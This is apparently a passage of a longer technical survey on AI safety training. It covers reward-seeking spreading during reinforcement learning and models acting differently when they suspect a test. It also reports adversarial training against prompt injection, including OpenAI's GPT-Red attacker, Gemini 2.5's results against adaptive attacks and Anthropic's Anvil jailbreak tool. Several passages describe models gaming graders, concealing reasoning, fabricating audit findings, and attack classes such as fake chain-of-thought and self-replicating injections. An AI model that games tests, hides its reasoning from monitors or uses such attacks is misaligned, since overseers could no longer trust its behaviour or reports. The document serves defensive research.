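A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. If the trait depends only on the text of the prompt and answer, the change in its average level is

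Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

A trait becomes more common if training makes the answers that show it more likely. For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers mention that this could be a test. The reward doesn't refer to tests, but those answers score slightly better, so a training step makes them 10% more likely and the rest 2.5% less likely. The covariance between mentioning a test and the relative change in an answer's probability is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, and the share of answers that mention a test rises from 20% to 22%.

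Soubki and colleagues tried this on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and it earned reward only for correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model learned to follow hints because this often earned reward, and it then followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched the measured change.

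### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

The usual remedy for a shortcut of this kind is more varied training. If hints are sometimes misleading, or honeypots come in many forms, the shortcut should stop increasing reward. Reward-seeking may be an exception because it increases reward in almost every training environment.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, shows how this could work. Let *p* be the chance that the model reasons about reward in some training environment. Let *s* be its average reward when it does, and *l* its average reward when it relies on “local” skills that it learned for that environment. Its expected reward is

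*R* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *l*

If training follows the gradient of *R*, and each of these quantities is a sigmoid of an underlying number, the push on *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*) and the push on *l* is proportional to (1 − *p*) · *l*(1 − *l*). With *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.3, the push on *p* is about 0.0003 and the push on *l* is about 0.21, or 700 times as large. In a single environment, the local skill would probably reach *s* long before reward-seeking became common, and the push on *p* would then disappear.

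If reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, and local skills don't carry over at all, adding environments increases the combined push towards reward-seeking. With 700 environments, it matches the push on each local skill. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, but in this model there is usually some number at which it overtakes the local skills. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same general pattern.

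Arguments like this one need testing on real training runs. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework meant to help with that. They use it to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training setups.

If variety does favour reward-seeking, that complicates the case for varied training, since training on the varied attacks described earlier did protect models better against unfamiliar attacks. Both effects could be real, because variety makes narrow cues less useful and pushes the model towards something more general, which could be either concern about harm or skill at predicting graders.

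The danger also seems smaller for jailbreaks than for agents under situational pressure. A model that suspects a test when it sees a hostile message will refuse, and its developers want it to refuse whether or not it is being tested. An agent that finds a chance to hide a mistake in ordinary work may see no sign of a test, and would then need another reason to behave well.

Training isn't guaranteed to favor reward-seeking, even in theory. The blog post assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as other skills do. Commenters objected that knowing what a grader rewards may help little without the skills a specific task requires. Others pointed out that many harmless abilities, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely. Honesty could also be a general strategy if graders reliably reward it.

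Some evidence supports this more hopeful outcome. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen traits such as truthfulness. On GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved those traits in held-out domains, raised scores on other alignment benchmarks and made the model more robust to prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. The results were much weaker on other models, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. But the benchmarks are also tests, so a model that had become better at pleasing graders might score higher on them too.

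### Telling recognition from better conduct

One response is to make the scenarios more realistic, so that they contain fewer signs of a test. This takes a lot of work, and even a factually accurate scenario can fail. Hobbhahn says a test about a successor system failed because OpenAI's o4-mini rejected the idea that a model called o4 existed. The researchers had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's incorrect assumptions.

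Automated auditors, the models that developers use to probe other models, often produce unrealistic scenarios as well. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to be a better auditor. Their first two reward schemes taught it to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and included some targets with nothing to find. The auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0 without separate training for realism, slightly above the 13.1 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Scenarios with these scores could still give a model plenty of signs that something is off.

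Researchers can also measure awareness directly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting the answers that mention a test gives only a lower bound, because a model can be aware without saying so. Internal measurements can catch some of this unstated awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that all of them represent evaluation and deployment differently in at least some layers. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

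To show that a model acts on an internal difference, researchers have to suppress the signal and see whether behaviour changes. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 test described earlier, suppression increased misbehaviour. Because suppression might also disturb other things inside the model, Hobbhahn treats the result as consistent with a causal effect but leaves some questions open.

The same method could improve comparisons between static and adversarial training if researchers tested each finished model twice, once normally and once with the awareness signal suppressed. Suppose an adversarially trained model misbehaves in 2% of normal runs and 15% of suppressed ones, while a statically trained model misbehaves in 8% and 10%. The statically trained model would probably be safer in real use, even though it would score worse on an ordinary benchmark.

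Training a model until such measurements no longer show a problem would be a mistake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalizing this reasoning may teach a model to conceal it, and developers would then lose their best way of checking.

Audits that differ from the training data are a further safeguard. Anthropic's honeypot training improved scores on similar honeypots but not on broader audits. Test recognition would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary overfitting, so the audits revealed the problem without identifying its cause. A model that recognizes audits in general could also pass the broader ones.

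For that reason, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that developers shouldn't rely on test results alone when deciding whether to continue building more advanced models. They should also be able to show that training gave the model no incentive to subvert them, that the model never tried to do so while staff were using it, and that its reasoning would have revealed an attempt. An outside tester with access only to the finished model can't check the first of these, because that requires examining the training environments and their graders.

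## Results from deployed models and outside attackers

OpenAI and Google have both used adversarial training on publicly released models. This training made attacks like those it included much less effective, often even in tasks the models had not trained on. However, attackers who searched for weaknesses in the finished models could still succeed. Neither company compares its model with an otherwise identical one trained only on fixed prompts, so their results can't show how much of the improvement required an adaptive attacker.

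### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI described in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. This is a far larger test of the same idea than the self-play experiments described earlier, which used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

GPT-Red mostly learned to write prompt injections. OpenAI took tasks it already used to train agents, such as browsing, handling email and writing code, and let the attacker edit a small part of what the agent reads. A round of training has five steps:

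1. The attacker receives a task, a goal such as leaking private data, and a place to put its text, such as the body of an email.
2. It tries out drafts on the defender, sees how the defender responds, and submits one final attack.
3. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't control. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
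5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack, as Liu and colleagues' attacker did against a frozen model. Defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's particular weakness. To check this, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen models and found that attacks that beat one model didn't always work when replayed on the other eight.

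Continuing to train the defenders also mattered. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker became better at beating the model it trained against but worse at beating others, and its attacks were more repetitive. The effects of the defender's adaptation and the variety of attacks are therefore hard to separate in this method, because an improving defender also leads to more varied attacks.

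OpenAI ran one controlled comparison, on a smaller GPT-5 model. It covered only direct prompt injections, in which a message tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. One defender trained against a frozen language model that wrote attacks without testing them, a second against a frozen model that could test its drafts, and a third against an attacker trained by self-play. The self-play defender improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. This is good evidence that training against an attacker that learns helps, and it agrees with Paulus and colleagues' result. But the frozen attackers also wrote new attacks during training, so none of these defenders learned from a fixed set of attacks.

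### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red kept adapting as GPT-5.6 changed. If GPT-Red didn't, GPT-5.6 learned from a very large and varied set of saved attacks, much like the agents in *PIPETTE*.

The most widely quoted result is about the attacker, GPT-Red, not GPT-5.6. In a copy of a public prompt injection contest from 2025, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios and goals were new to GPT-Red, so its skill generalizes. However, GPT-Red could practise on the target, which explains some of the gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test its drafts.

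The next table gives the results for GPT-5.6 and what was new to the model in each test.

| Test | Result | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attempts succeed | The tasks, but not the attacker |
| GPT-Red in the copied contest | Under 4% of attempts succeed | The scenarios and goals, but not the attacker |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning | Under 10% succeed, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1 | Probably little, since an early GPT-Red discovered this class |
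| Strongest GPT-Red attacks, unfamiliar datasets and an unfamiliar domain | Model resists more than 50%, and up to 89% | Attacks, datasets or the whole domain, depending on the test |
| Saved human attacks from the contest | None succeed | The attackers and scenarios, but the attacks are fixed |

The figure of 0.05% is the most impressive but tells us little about unfamiliar attackers, because the same model wrote the training attacks.

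The fourth row is the better test of generalization. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset in each domain, and everything related to agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the test attacks, so it had learned more than the particular examples, but a substantial share still worked. Some of these failures may be grading errors, and the attacks are unusually strong by design, so the results don't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

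OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 fails six times less often on the company's hardest direct injection benchmark than its best released model from four months earlier. OpenAI probably trained that earlier model on attacks from a predecessor of GPT-Red, because it had used such predecessors for every release since at least GPT-5.3. If so, this comparison is between weaker and stronger adversarial training.

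GPT-5.1 is the closest thing to a baseline. It had a good deal of robustness training, but not against a strong automated attacker. On one set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, it resisted 5.2%, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The two models are several releases apart and differ in many other ways, so we can't credit the whole improvement to GPT-Red.

The gains apparently didn't come from general caution. OpenAI reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it also tested for over-refusal.

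GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) adds that human testers will keep working on the areas where it is weak. The results are therefore mainly about prompt injection. They shouldn't be taken as evidence of how well a model resists a patient human who argues with it, because training on single messages gives only partial protection in long conversations.

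New kinds of attack have also kept appearing. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in September GPT-Red found injections that simulated agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against these injections. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar approach to OpenAI's browser agent, in which an automated attacker looked for weaknesses so that OpenAI could fix them before real attackers used them. Developers who work this way continue adversarial training with each release.

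### Gemini 2.5 before and after adaptive attacks

Google has published more about where its adversarial training failed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore hidden instructions. The researchers generated varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools, and ran three automated attacks to find texts that made it leak private data. Another model used the successful texts as examples to write thousands more. To get good answers to train on, the researchers gave Gemini an added warning about private data and kept the answers in which it did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini on this large saved set of attacks and also used some adversarial reinforcement learning.

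They then reran the three attacks on the finished model. Each attack searches for a single text that works in as many conversations as possible. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best text made the model leak a passport number. TAP and Actor-Critic produce ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random tokens. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

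| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was 47 percentage points. Protection against random tokens was nearly complete and carried over to the calendar tool, but protection against ordinary language was much weaker. TAP still succeeded against the model almost every time on the calendar tool, and it found its best text after 2,160 queries, half as many as it needed against Gemini 2.0.

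Shi and colleagues tested both models on 1,799 prompts containing saved attacks that had been optimized against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested it only with these saved attacks.

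The training may have helped more than the table shows, because Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues found that models that are better at following instructions can be easier to attack. But the training examples came from the same three attacks used in the comparison, so the table doesn't show how the model would handle a new family of attacks.

Adversarial training didn't visibly make Gemini 2.5 Flash less useful. At launch, the trained model scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences.

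Adaptive attacks aren't always the stronger test. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on eight other defences for Gemini 2.0, and in eight of the 24 cases, reusing old attacks worked better than adapting the attack to the defence. They suspect that some defences give the attack's search misleading feedback without making the model any safer. A careful tester should therefore run both adapted and old attacks and report the stronger attack's result.

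### Attackers who had no part in the training

OpenAI and Google tested their models mainly with attackers they had also used in training. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked other people's defences, choosing an attack method for each one.

One of the 12 defences they broke, Data Sentinel, is a prompt-injection detector that was adversarially trained. Its developers used a min-max objective so that it would hold up against adaptive attacks, and in their own tests it missed almost no injections. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case and made the protected model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Searching for attacks during training therefore isn't enough if the search covers too narrow a range, which was also KataGo's problem. Data Sentinel is only one small detector, though, so this result doesn't mean that training on GPT-Red's scale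 would fail in the same way.

They also attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Model Armor, a filter sold by Google, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Google had adversarially trained the Gemini 2.5 models, so the attack had to overcome both that training and the filter.

They gave the attacker plenty of computation because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. They don't claim that every real attacker would have this much. A search that uses less computation can still be informative, as it was for the agents in *PIPETTE*.

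People are still useful attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, saved attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded on 69%, and at least one person succeeded on every scenario. OpenAI's finding that GPT-Red easily beat humans is compatible with this, because Nasr and colleagues counted any success by a large group, whereas OpenAI seems to have scored the individual attacks that people had written for each scenario. The targets and the effort also differed.

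Public contests give a rougher picture of how models have changed over time. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, interviewed Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, which tests models for the leading developers. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson says developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

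The company's October 2026 contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI, offered $300,000 for hijacking agents through hidden instructions. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If contestants find fewer successful attacks, a shortage of good attackers could be part of the reason. The models in the public contests also have their usual guardrails, so a contest can't measure how much of the protection comes from training.

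### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who makes *K* independent attempts against GPT-5.6, each with a chance *p* of success, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, the formula given earlier.

For the copied contest, take *p* = 4%, the upper end of OpenAI's figure. With 10 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

The table extends this to more attempts and to the 0.05% rate for direct injections. The middle row shows the case where all the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios.

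| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 4% of the time | 4% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 4% of scenarios always fail and the rest never do | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Every scenario fails 0.05% of the time | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

The first two rows have the same average attack success rate per attempt, but a persistent attacker can break nearly every scenario in the first and gains nothing from repeated attempts in the second. Real models probably fall between the two. The average alone leaves out what users most need to know, so it would help if developers also published the share of scenarios broken after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

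If each attempt independently succeeds with a small probability *p*, an attacker needs about 0.69/*p* attempts for an even chance of success, or about 17 attempts at 4% and 1,400 at 0.05%. Cutting the failure rate to a sixth therefore means the attacker needs about six times as many attempts. This helps if each attempt costs money or risks a ban, but a program can send thousands of messages cheaply.

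The formula may also underestimate a good attacker because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. OpenAI compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that could see the results of its earlier attempts. With the same number of queries, the attacker that could see its results broke more tasks, and its advantage was greatest when both had many queries. An "attempt" by GPT-Red can also include practice on the target before the final attack, so it isn't equivalent to a single message from an ordinary user.

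With prompt injections, the attacker doesn't have to target the same person repeatedly. If 100,000 agents each read one malicious email and each has a 0.05% chance of obeying it, about 50 will obey. An attacker who finds a text that works widely also has to search only once. TAP needed 2,160 queries against Gemini 2.5 to produce a single text that worked in 94.6% of the test conversations.

### Filters around the model

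Developers usually put other protections around a model, such as classifiers that block suspicious requests and answers. An attack then has to get past both:

chance of success = (chance of passing the filters) × (chance that the model complies if it does)

If 5% of attacks pass the filters and the model complies with 20% of those, 1% of all attacks succeed. A model that always complies would have the same 1% rate behind a filter that stops 99% of attacks. Only tests with the filters off can show what training achieved. OpenAI's copied contest left out outside protections, so the rate of under 4% reflects GPT-5.6's own resistance.

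A simple warning in the prompt can reduce attack success more than adversarial training does. Shi and colleagues tested an instruction, placed after the untrusted text, that told Gemini not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, the TAP attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, but only 6.2% of the time when this warning was added. The warning alone reduced TAP's success against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. The warning isn't a general solution, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information, and Shi and colleagues think it may be overfitted to their simple tests.

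Anthropic has built an automated attacker, Anvil, mainly to test such filters. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Anvil runs many copies of Claude that adjust their requests to the target's responses. On dangerous biology questions, the jailbreaks it found were more serious than those found by human testers in 23 of 24 combinations of question and filter, and equally serious in the other. In one round, the human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions.

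In cybersecurity tests, Anvil got protected models to complete the task in all 24 task-model combinations, each within 3.5 hours. But most tasks took 1,000 to 10,000 messages with the protections on, compared with 100 to 1,000 with them off, and the protections raised the cost by a factor of up to 28.

Anvil had advantages an outsider would lack. It could probe the scores the filters gave its requests, and it ran on Claude models with their own protections switched off. When Anthropic turned these protections on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, so a criminal with an ordinary Claude account couldn't easily copy it. But capable models without such protections may become widely available. Anthropic reports that government testers in the United States and Britain had also found weaknesses in its filters, before and after deployment.

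Anthropic also used Anvil while improving filters that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. The results allow a rare comparison between saved attacks, adaptive attacks and real use.

| Measure | Earlier filters | Later filters |
|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
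| Successful extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in live traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The share of saved attacks that got through fell by a factor of almost 80, but Anvil needed only about three times as many requests as before. The measures have different units, so the factors aren't directly comparable, but a developer who looked only at the first row would think the problem was nearly solved. Live attacks also became less successful, which suggests the improvement mattered in practice. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period and doesn't attribute the whole decline to Anvil.

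Even a very strong automated attacker can miss strategies that people find. Anthropic sorted samples of the biology attacks into 54 strategies. Anvil and the human testers both found 30 of them, Anvil alone found 6, and the humans alone found 18. Anvil's own strategies were generally more effective, with a median score of 0.65 compared with 0.38 for those that only humans found. But if Anthropic trained a filter only on Anvil's attacks from this sample, the training data would include no examples of a third of the strategies.
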